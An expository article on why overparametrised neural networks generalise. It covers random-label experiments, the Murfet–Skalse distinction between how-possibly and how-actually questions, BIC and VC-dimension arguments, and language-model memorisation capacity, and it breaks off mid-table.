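# Two questions about generalisation in deep learning: how overparametrised models can generalise at all, and why neural networks do so on natural data

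## What generalisation is, and the experiment that made it a puzzle

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to predict correctly on data that was not used to build it. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A learning algorithm sets the parameters so that the function reproduces the known answers for a set of training examples. Neural networks, the family of models behind most present-day artificial intelligence, often generalise very well, even though they tend to have many more parameters than training examples. Statisticians have long treated that as a bad sign, because a model with so many parameters can match its training examples exactly, including their errors and chance patterns, and still predict badly on new data.

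This raises two questions. The first is how an overparametrised model, one with more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data, can generalise well despite the classical penalties on complexity. The second is why neural networks in particular do generalise well on natural data, meaning the images, text and other real-world datasets where people have observed them to succeed.

### A network with 500,000 parameters

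An example from the essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* illustrates most of the vocabulary. It is a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as 784 numbers, and its label is a digit from 0 to 9. The network computes weighted sums of the 784 numbers in a layer of "hidden" units and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It then combines the results into ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. A single hidden layer of about 630 units gives the network about 500,000 parameters, since each unit has 784 incoming weights, one offset and ten outgoing weights.

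Training starts from random parameter values. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. It then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this with the next batch, and goes through the whole training set many times.

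Training changes the parameters, but predictions depend on the function the network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule θ ↦ f_θ, which assigns to each setting θ of the parameters the function f_θ that the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the network's answer unchanged on every possible image. With 630 hidden units, there are 630 × 629 × 628 × … × 1 such reorderings, each a different point in parameter space that gives the same function.

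### Two kinds of error, and the gap between them

The training error is the share of the 50,000 training images that the network mislabels. People care about the true error, which is the probability that the network mislabels a new image from the same source. Nobody can compute this exactly, since it would take an unlimited supply of images. Practitioners therefore keep some images (10,000 in MNIST) away from the learning algorithm and estimate the true error by the test error, the share of these images that the network mislabels. The estimate is quite good. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated that for their own MNIST networks, 10,000 test images put the upper bound on the true error only half a percentage point above the test error. The estimate assumes that old and new images are independent draws from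 one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though one that the generalisation puzzle does not put in doubt.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Put the other way round:

error on new data = training error + generalisation gap

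A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee a low test error. A model that ignores the image and picks a digit at random is wrong on about 90% of both the training images and new ones, so its gap is about zero even though it is useless. A lookup table that stores all 50,000 training images with their labels, and guesses on anything else, has no training error but 90% test error, a gap of 90 points. A good digit classifier needs both a low training error and a small gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that classical theory concentrates on the gap, and that a bound on the gap doesn't determine how large either error is.

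The two notions are easy to confuse because they coincide when a model fits every training example exactly, which is called interpolation. The training error is then zero, so the gap equals the error on new data. Modern networks often interpolate or come very close. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, a simpler task than in the running example. The network was similar to the one in that example, with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters. It misclassified 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of the test images, whereas guessing would misclassify 50%.

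### What the training data leave open

The running example has ten parameters for every image. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* compares it to a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points. Passing through every point still leaves the polynomial about 450,000 degrees of freedom, so the curve can take almost any shape between and beyond the points, and hardly anyone would trust its predictions.

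There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the 10,000 test images of digits, and a perfect fit to the training images does not by itself rule out any of them. Only about 10⁶¹⁵ of these labellings are correct on at least 98% of the images. This count would not matter if the network could express only sensible functions, but according to the same essay, one can often fit a network to the true training labels and to random labels on the test images at the same time. So the network can express functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) says that these typically outnumber the functions that generalise well by many orders of magnitude.

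Training nevertheless tends to end at one of the rare good functions. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learner that gives a single answer has an inductive bias, including the polynomial, but it succeeds only if that bias suits the data.

### The random-label experiment

Researchers knew of the tension between the size of neural networks and their success at generalising long before deep learning became an industry; *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014. The present debate starts with an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, usually cited as 2017, when it appeared at a conference). They took standard image datasets and trained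 each network twice, once on the true labels and once on labels drawn at random from the available classes, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, and the team did not change the training settings.

The second copy has no relation between images and labels to learn. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that, with k classes, test accuracy should therefore be no better than 1/k. Training did not stall, though one might have expected it to.

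The main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained smaller versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, as well as plain fully connected networks. Convolutional networks scan an image with small shared filters. The results below are for training without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, and are given as error rates, converted from the published accuracies.

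| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0.00% | 14.25% | 0.00% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.00% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0.00% | 47.61% | 0.00% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, 1 layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0.00% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

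(Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap, while Valle Pérez and colleagues use the same words for the error on new data itself. With training errors this close to zero the difference hardly shows, but elsewhere it does.)

The same thing happened at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Without any change to its settings, the full-sized Inception V3 network reached a training error of 4.80% on random labels, with a test error of 99.89%, which is chance. On the true labels, its training error was 0.47% and its test error was 40.20%. Dziugaite and Roy ran the same test on their small MNIST network and found 0.7% training error and 50.8% test error on random labels, again chance for two classes. Fitting the random labels took 120 passes through the data, compared with the 20 they used for the true labels.

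Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 images and raised that fraction from zero to one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while the test error rose steadily to 90%. At intermediate levels, then, a network can fit thousands of wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones. The networks also fitted the labels when the images were scrambled or replaced with random pixels, and they started to converge sooner than on real photographs with random labels. A likely reason is that random images lie further apart from one another than photographs of similar things do, which makes it easier to assign each one an arbitrary label.

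A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 digit images that comes to 100,784 weights, a fifth of what the running example has. The construction first projects the images onto a line, giving each a different number. It then gives each image its own hidden unit, which switches on just below that image's number and stays on above it. The image with the smallest number activates only the first unit, the next image activates the first two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights one at a time, each to fit its own image without changing the output for the earlier ones. This network has 50,000 hidden units and an unusual shape, and the theorem proves only that it exists. The experiment shows that ordinary training finds such solutions in ordinary networks.

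### The runs without regularisers

The networks might generalise because practitioners add regularisers, which discourage needlessly complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues examined three: data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

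Removing the regularisers had a modest effect on CIFAR-10. The small Inception network had a test error of 10.95% with random cropping and weight decay, and 14.25% with neither. AlexNet's test errors were 18.78% and 23.93%. Weight decay changed the test error of the larger fully connected network by about one percentage point, and that of the smaller one by almost nothing. Removing regularisers had a larger effect on ImageNet, where the test error was 22.16% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, 27.05% with augmentation alone, 32.82% with weight decay alone and 40.20% with none of the three. Only the ImageNet runs used dropout, and the runs on true labels never used it without augmentation and weight decay, so its separate contribution is unknown.

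Removing every regulariser raises the error from 22% to 40%, a large loss for anyone who wants to use the classifier. But guessing would give 99.9%, so most of the improvement over guessing remains. In most cases, regularisers also failed to prevent the networks from fitting noise. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still matched 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, though AlexNet with weight decay did not converge on random labels. These numbers support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for a small generalisation gap. Their remark that all the models still generalise very well without it overstates the performance of the fully connected networks, which get about half the CIFAR-10 test images wrong.

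### What follows about capacity

The two runs of the small Inception network use the same architecture, number of parameters, optimiser, settings and images, yet the gap is 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Capacity, the range of labellings a model can fit, is also the same in both runs, so it cannot account for the difference. Since the network can fit random labels, its capacity alone does not explain its success on real ones.

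Capacity also doesn't explain why some networks generalise better than others. The larger fully connected network has slightly more parameters than the small Inception network, and both interpolate the true labels and the random ones, but the fully connected network has a test error of 48% and the Inception network 14%.

The older explanation would have survived if training could reach only a few of the vast number of functions a network may be able to represent. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the updated version of their paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) call the size of this reachable set the effective capacity. If it were small, classical bounds would apply to the reachable set. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the results on random labels rule this out. A small reachable set would keep the gap between training error and error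 on new images small on any data. With random labels, the error on new images is unavoidably 90%, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

The experiment does not contradict the classical bounds, which promise a small gap when capacity is low but do not predict failure when it is high. It also does not show that networks fit real labels by memorising them. *Memorization in image classification* (2026), which still uses random-label training as a test bed, cites evidence that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise. Networks can also learn something about the images when the labels are purely random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that, under some conditions, a network first trained this way can do better when it is then trained on new images with real labels.

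Other models besides neural networks can also fit noise and still predict well when trained on real labels. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that works with a probability distribution over functions, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues. An answer to the first question must therefore cover such models too, and why one architecture does better than another on photographs or digits needs a further explanation.

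## The two questions and how to tell them apart

The distinction between the two questions comes from an online discussion in November 2023. Joar Skalse had published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, replied in the comments. Singular learning theory is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of its parameters and updates these probabilities as it sees data. Skalse accepted Watanabe's theorems as mathematics but denied that they explain why neural networks generalise.

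Murfet replied that people who talk about the generalisation puzzle mean two related but distinct things. The first is how overparametrised models can generalise well despite classical readings of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He gave the example of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a model by half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter. The second is why neural networks, among all possible overparametrised models, do generalise well in practice. He added that saying something is possible is much weaker than explaining why it happens.

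### The posts behind the dispute

Skalse was objecting partly to two introductions to the theory, Liam Carroll's *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* and Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Hoogland's post equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, fewer parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. Carroll's post cited the random-label experiment just before telling readers what the theory could help explain. Skalse thought this made Carroll's post look like an answer to the second question, and he pointed out that neither post discussed the difference between the two questions.

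Murfet at first defended both Carroll and Hoogland. He argued that Carroll had claimed only that one can now understand why such models "have the capacity to generalise well", and that Hoogland had called the theory a promising route and listed many obstacles, though he admitted that Hoogland's title was clickbait. Carroll defended his own title as ambiguous enough. He said that almost nobody had heard of the theory when he wrote, and that he preferred to catch readers' attention first and add the qualifications later.

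Murfet then conceded the broader point that readers could naturally conclude from these posts that the theory had something profound to offer on the second question. He had met people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed the theory had resolved that question. He called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair.

They agreed on the substance more than the essay's title suggests. Murfet thought that singular learning theory comes close to resolving the first question, but he had reservations about its reliance on the limit of infinite data, the difference between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent, and whether some of its technical assumptions hold in practice. Skalse didn't find the first question very mysterious. He argued that an ideal Bayesian reasoner should give some probability to every computable hypothesis, so it hardly matters whether a model is "overparametrised".

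They also agreed that singular learning theory does not answer the second question. Murfet wrote that any answer needs an ingredient specific to neural networks, and that nobody yet understands what distinguishes networks from other singular models or what "natural" data are. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and added a note to his essay linking to Murfet's comment. They disagreed about how close anyone is to an answer. Murfet said the question is still open, though he thinks the theory at least reduces it to why a few measurable quantities are low for networks on natural data. Skalse claims in his essay to have the actual explanation, based on the parameter-function map. In the discussion he said, a little more cautiously, that studying this map seems to get much closer to a solution.

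### How something can happen, and why it does

The first question arises because it seems impossible for overparametrised models to generalise. Philosophers of science call the kind of answer it needs a how-possibly explanation. Pearson's *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (2018) traces the idea to William Dray, who wrote in 1957 that we sometimes want an explanation because what happened seemed impossible. The explanation then has to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened", and a single well-understood case is enough to do that.

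In a small example, 1,000 positions in a row each have a label of 0 or 1, and a model has one parameter per position, so it can represent any labelling. The training data are the labels at positions 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 995, which gives ten parameters per training example, the same ratio as in the digit network with 500,000 parameters. The learner fits the training labels, whatever they are, and gives each remaining position the label of the nearest training position. If the true labels are 0 up to some point and 1 from there on, it gets at most five of the remaining 900 positions wrong, all close to the switch. The number of parameters determines which labellings the model can represent, but its predictions depend on which labelling the learner picks.

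*How to Explain How-Possibly*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. Real networks that fit their training data and then predicted well had already shown that overparametrised models can generalise. The row of positions adds an explanation of how, because one can follow every step from the learner's rule to its low error. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) describes another kind of answer, which removes a misunderstanding about what one's existing beliefs imply. Part of the answer to the first question is of this kind, since the classical bounds never implied that a model with high capacity must generalise badly.

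The second question differs from the first in two ways. It concerns what actually happens when people train networks on photographs or text, so an answer must show that a mechanism is at work, not just that it might be. Verreault-Julien (2018) distinguishes more generally between how-possibly explanations, which establish claims about possible explanations, and how-actually explanations, which establish claims about actual ones. The second question is also contrastive. An answer must explain why networks generalise well when other equally flexible models do not, so it must identify a difference between them.

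Skalse's essay suggests that extra parameters usually help a network and are likely to hurt a polynomial. A commenter objected that in many regression tasks polynomials also keep improving as one adds higher powers, once they have more than enough parameters to fit the data. Gaussian processes can do well too. So it is safer to ask why a network outperforms a particular alternative on a particular kind of data than to assume that only networks succeed.

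Philosophers disagree about the relation between how-possibly and how-actually explanations, as Bokulich (2014) notes in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*. According to Pearson, Robert Brandon treats a how-possibly explanation as an incomplete how-actually explanation, with only part of the evidence it needs. Dray thought that the two answer different kinds of questions, so a how-possibly explanation can be complete.

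Dray's and Brandon's views each fit part of the debate about generalisation. The row of positions fits Dray's view, since it needs no further evidence to answer the first question, and no amount of evidence would turn it into an explanation of image classifiers. The hypothesis that networks favour simple functions is closer to what Brandon had in mind. It is a candidate explanation of what real networks do, and experiments can strengthen or weaken it. Someone who objects that a theory "only shows how networks might generalise" may therefore mean that it is a finished answer to the first question or that it is an unproven answer to the second.

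A very general theory can also be a how-possibly explanation. Reinhard (2025), in *Elucidating and embedding*, distinguishes between specifying a possible process for a phenomenon and showing where the phenomenon fits in a wider space of possibilities. The row of positions specifies a possible process. Singular learning theory, which covers a huge class of models, arguably does something closer to showing where the phenomenon fits. Its theorems apply to networks that meet its assumptions but also to many other models, so they do not by themselves distinguish networks from those models.

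A full account of why neural networks generalise on natural data would also show how at least one kind of overparametrised model can generalise, but showing how such a model can generalise would not explain why networks do so on natural data. Pearson quotes Alexander Rosenberg on the same asymmetry in biology, where it makes sense to ask for a why-necessary explanation after a how-possible one, but not the other way round.

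### Two tests for a proposed explanation

**Would the explanation apply equally to an overparametrised model that generalises badly?** If so, it cannot answer the second question. Suppose the learner in the row-of-positions example instead gives each new position the opposite of the nearest training position's label. The model still has 1,000 parameters, can still represent every labelling and still fits the training data. But when the true labels switch once, it gets at least 895 of the 900 new positions wrong. An explanation of the original learner's success based only on what the two learners share would wrongly predict that this one succeeds too.

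Skalse applied this test to Murfet's claim that networks obey Occam's razor in the formal sense of Carroll's post. Murfet had argued that networks, treated as Bayesian learners, satisfy a formula of Watanabe's that generalises the BIC. Skalse asked whether his own counterexample, a polynomial model he had designed to prefer complicated functions, would then obey Occam's razor too. He had chosen the model to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the formula should also apply to it. The formula may still help answer the first question, but something else has to distinguish networks from the polynomial model.

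The same test causes trouble for part of Skalse's own explanation, which is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complex ones. Another commenter pointed out that a version of this holds for any model whose parameter-function map has a short description. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Roughly, if a function takes up a large share of the parameter space, the map and a few bits to locate that region are enough to describe it. A function with no short description can therefore have only a small share. This is just as true of polynomial fitting, and it doesn't guarantee a large share for any particular simple function. According to the commenter, an explanation needs to show why networks neglect fewer useful simple functions than other models do.

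**Does it rely on some property of networks and some property of the data?** Murfet's demand for an ingredient specific to networks covers the first half of this question. The earlier learner that copies the nearest label shows why the data matter too. If the true labels alternate, with 0 at odd positions and 1 at even ones, it predicts 0 everywhere because every training position is odd. It then gets all 500 even positions wrong, although only the data have changed. Louis (2025) notes in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that a network's bias towards simplicity does not automatically lead to good generalisation, because the data must also be simple in a similar sense.

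An explanation can pass this second test and still leave much unexplained. One commenter on Skalse's essay imagined fitting a model with four hidden units to data generated by a network with three. Because one unit is spare, the parameters can vary continuously without changing the function, for instance by splitting one unit's contribution between two. A Bayesian learner will then tend to favour functions that a smaller network could compute. The argument involves both networks and data, but Skalse asked whether the commenter was simply assuming that the inductive bias of networks suits the world. The commenter replied that he was assuming only that small networks are a better match for whatever generates real data. This assumption sounds weaker, but someone still has to show that it is true of photographs or text.

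### A different pair of questions

Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their colleagues also distinguish two questions about generalisation, but theirs differ from Murfet's. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* asks why overparametrised deep networks generalise at all, and separately how architecture and training settings can improve networks that already generalise reasonably well. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks* (2025), makes roughly the same division. It asks why highly expressive networks can learn functions that generalise, and why the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, affect how well the networks generalise.

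The question of why neural networks generalise at all combines Murfet's two questions. People ask it because classical theory gives no guarantee for overparametrised models, which is the concern of the first question, but it is specifically about neural networks, as the second is. A how-possibly explanation may therefore not answer what these papers call "question 1".

Their other question is about smaller differences in test error. In one of their experiments, a fully connected network learned a two-class version of MNIST from 10,000 images. Its average test error was 1.13% when each training step used a batch of 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Making the steps four times larger reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, about the same as the 2.20% for batches of 128. These differences matter to anyone who builds classifiers, but all of these networks do far better than guessing,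 which would give an error of 50%. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* warns against confusing the two questions, and classes as tuning much of the research on batch size and on "flat" solutions, where small parameter changes barely raise the loss.

Architecture is hard to place in this scheme. The paper treats it as a way to improve a network that already works, but the small Inception network did far better on the CIFAR-10 photographs than the fully connected one, too large a difference to call fine adjustment. In Murfet's division, that difference belongs to the second question because both networks are flexible models and the data is natural.

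### Language models with more tokens than parameters

Large language models are a hard case, because many of them are not overparametrised for most of their training. They learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) put the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 100 or more for contemporary language models in general. They give the example of a Llama 3 model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The digit network, by comparison, has a tenth of an image per parameter.

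Tokens and parameters are different units, so you can't tell from the ratio alone whether such a model could store its training text. Morris and colleagues measured storage in bits. They trained small GPT-type models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to encode the dataset. As they made the dataset larger, the saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

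Other set-ups give different figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for another family of models trained on random labels.

The disagreement hardly matters for the Llama model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, it would be one for every 470. Even someone with a perfect knowledge of the language would need far more information than that to reconstruct the text. The model is 400 times larger than the largest one in the capacity experiments, so this is a big extrapolation, but the conclusion would hold even if the true capacity were ten times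 higher. The model cannot fit its training text exactly, so the first question does not arise in the form that applies to the digit network.

There is also evidence that the generalisation gap is small. Morris and colleagues tried to tell training texts from unseen ones by checking whether the model's loss was below a cutoff. They fitted a formula to their results, which predicts that at 100 or more tokens per parameter this test works no better than guessing for an average text, because the loss is about the same on training and unseen text. They checked the formula on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Most predictions were close, though one was off by nine points.

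Classical theory counts independent examples, and tokens in the same document are far from independent. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the Llama model would have about two documents per parameter, a much smaller margin than 1,900 tokens per parameter. A model can also memorise passages that occur many times in its training text. And developers often train a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. With 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the same model would have 1,600 parameters per token, and the question of how overparametrised models can generalise at all would fully apply again.

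The second question remains even without these complications. Skalse holds that generalisation is mysterious only when there is little training data relative to what a model can express. That is reasonable for the gap between training and test error, but a model with a small gap can still predict badly. The classical theorem that Skalse cites in the discussion guarantees that, with enough data, a learner that minimises its training error comes close to the best function it can express. How well that function predicts depends on the model and the data. With that much data, the second question compares neural networks with other models of a similar size, rather than with other overparametrised models.

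Experiments by Morris and colleagues show how much the data matter. When they trained models on real text, performance on new text got worse as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest, as one theory, that a model that can no longer store every example separately has to use information that several examples share, and so begins to generalise. Models of the same kind also ran out of space on random sequences, but they stored what they could and learned nothing that would help with a new sequence, because random sequences have nothing in common.

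## Why counting parameters seems to rule out good generalisation

Two classical arguments suggest that the digit network, with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 training images, should predict badly. One comes from Bayesian statistics and penalises a model for each parameter. The other comes from statistical learning theory, which bounds the generalisation gap by the capacity of a class of models. The mathematics of both arguments is sound, but each also relies on a false premise.

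### The price of a parameter

A Bayesian can compare models by their evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels on average over all its parameter settings. If φ(θ) is the prior probability of the setting θ, and p(D | θ) is the probability of the labels D under that setting, the evidence is

Z = ∫ p(D | θ) φ(θ) dθ

The evidence Z measures prediction as well as fit. If a Bayesian learner receives the images one at a time and predicts each label from the earlier examples, the log-probabilities it gives to the correct labels add up to exactly log Z. So −log Z is its total log loss from predicting each label before seeing it.

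For the digit network, this integral runs over 500,000 dimensions, so one has to approximate it. Write L(θ) for the average loss per example, so that p(D | θ) = exp(−nL(θ)) for n examples. The Laplace approximation assumes that L has a single lowest point, θ̂, and that only the settings close to it contribute much to the integral. The slope is zero at the lowest point, so nearby

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

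where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The quantity under the integral is now a bell curve in d dimensions, with d the number of parameters, and the standard formula for the volume under such a curve gives

−log Z ≈ nL(θ̂) + (d/2) log n + [½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(θ̂)]

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) drops the terms in square brackets, because they do not grow with n, and keeps nL(θ̂) + (d/2) log n, where a lower score is better. With n examples, the data narrow each parameter down to a range of width proportional to 1/√n. Each parameter therefore shrinks the well-fitting share of the prior by a factor of about √n, which adds ½ log n to the penalty.

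In the running example, the penalty is 500,000 × ½ ln 50,000, or about 2.7 million nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). A perfect fit would give every training label a probability of 1 and reduce the other term to zero. Guessing uniformly among the ten digits uses no parameters and has a loss of ln 10 nats per image, or about 115,000 nats in total. BIC therefore ranks guessing far above a network that fits the training labels perfectly.

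By this score, no model with more than about 21,000 parameters could beat guessing on 50,000 images, even if it fitted them perfectly. A network of this shape could therefore have at most 26 hidden units, instead of 630. The full network would need about 1.55 million images to beat guessing, even with a perfect fit. Taken literally as an estimate of −log Z, the score also implies that a Bayesian learner with this network would lose 54 nats per image, while guessing loses only 2.3.

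### Where the derivation breaks down

The false premise is that the likelihood has one peak with an invertible curvature matrix H. Having several peaks is a smaller problem than having a non-invertible H. Every good parameter setting has 630 × 629 × … × 1 copies that differ only in the order of the hidden units, but summing over that many separate peaks raises log Z by only about 3,400 nats.

Flat directions are a worse problem, because a bell curve is the wrong shape for them. Suppose each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, as is common. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. There is therefore a whole curve of settings with the same loss. The curvature along it is zero, which makes det H zero and the approximate evidence infinite.

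This rescaling gives one flat direction per hidden unit, and removing 630 parameters from the count would reduce the penalty by only another 3,400 nats. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes the same point about redundant parameters in general, that there are too few of them to solve the puzzle. Some parameter settings, however, have far more flat directions. If 100 hidden units are enough to fit the data and the other 530 have outgoing weights of zero, the incoming weights and offsets of those 530, which total 416,050 parameters, can take any values without affecting the function. Singular learning theory corrects the penalty for such cases by replacing d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be much smaller.

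BIC would be unreliable for the digit network even without flat directions. It is an approximation for large n and fixed d, but this network has ten parameters per image. One of the terms that BIC drops, (d/2) log 2π, is about 460,000 nats, four times what a perfect fit would gain over guessing. So BIC gives no reason to expect the network to predict badly, but correcting it doesn't yet explain why the network should predict well.

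### Capacity and the uniform guarantee

Statistical learning theory starts from a model class, the set of functions that a model can compute, and needs no prior or assumption about peaks. For two labels, a class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row. They can't separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

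A class has the uniform convergence property if, on a large enough training set, the training error is probably close to the true error for all its functions at once. This has to hold for every distribution that the data might come from. The advantage of covering all the functions is that it no longer matters which one the learner picks. The central theorem, from 1971, is that a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, quote the textbook version for the number of examples needed. Solved for the gap, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

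|true error − training error| ≤ √( C (v + log(1/δ)) / n )

where v is the VC dimension and C is a constant that is the same for all classes. Halving the guaranteed gap takes about four times as much data.

We don't need to know C or v to see how weak any such bound must be for a neural network. The bound must hold even when a coin toss decides each label, and Dziugaite and Roy's network fitted such labels almost perfectly while its test error stayed at chance. A valid bound for that class of networks and that number of images therefore cannot be much below 50 percentage points. Guaranteeing at most 50% error is vacuous, since guessing achieves the same.

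The argument from capacity wrongly assumes that a model without a guarantee of good generalisation will generalise badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every distribution. The model in the row-of-positions example has a VC dimension of 1,000, ten times the number of training labels, yet copying the nearest label works well when the true labels switch only once. A guarantee for every distribution must also cover the labellings on which that rule fails, so it cannot reflect how well the rule does on the easy ones.

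Classical theory also has a more flexible guarantee for very rich models, based on a method Vapnik named structural risk minimisation. One divides the functions into a sequence of classes of increasing capacity and chooses the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for its class. Like BIC, this method trades some fit for lower complexity. But fitting every training label with a network, without explicit regularisation, apparently involves no such trade, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case either.

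### Noisy labels

Noise in the labels makes it even harder to explain interpolation by a small gap. Suppose that 10% of all labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, in old and new data alike. Even the best possible classifier then disagrees with 10% of new labels. An interpolating network therefore has a gap of at least 10 points, whether it trains on 50,000 images or 50 billion. More generally, if the best possible classifier has an error of q, then for any interpolating function h

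true error of h − training error of h = true error of h ≥ q

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous in this situation. That is slightly too strong if a vacuous bound is one that guarantees nothing better than guessing, because a bound of exactly 10 points would show that the network predicts as well as anything can. The argument does rule out a bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow, which uniform convergence would provide. But an interpolating model can be close to the best possible predictor even if its gap stays large. The argument matters less for the digit images if few of their labels are wrong.

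### Simple classes and simple functions

Both arguments resemble Occam's razor, but the theorems about capacity concern the simplicity of a class of functions, not of the individual functions in it. Consider 1,000 lookup tables, fixed in advance, each of which assigns a random label of 0 or 1 to every possible image. Each table would take an enormous list to write down. Yet the class cannot shatter ten images, because ten images have 1,024 possible labellings and there are only 1,000 tables. With 50,000 training images, a standard bound for finite classes guarantees with 95% probability that all 1,000 tables have a gap of at most about one percentage point, even though every table is wrong about half the time on both training images and new ones.

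The small number of functions is therefore what matters, and their individual simplicity is "only incidental", a phrase Sterkenburg and colleagues quote from Judea Pearl in 1978. A class of simple functions does tend to have low capacity, because on the usual definitions there are fewer simple functions than complex ones. But the theorems don't show that a simple function from a rich class will predict well, and the same philosophers find this gap in newer explanations of deep learning. They add that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

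The number of parameters can be a very poor guide to capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give Vapnik's example of the classifiers that output 1 where the sine curve sin(αx) is positive and 0 elsewhere. This family has a single parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

Suppose that one wants the labels 0, 1 and 0 at the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting α = 1011π does this:

| x | αx | αx after removing full turns of 2π | Sign of the sine | Label |
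|---|---|---|---|---|
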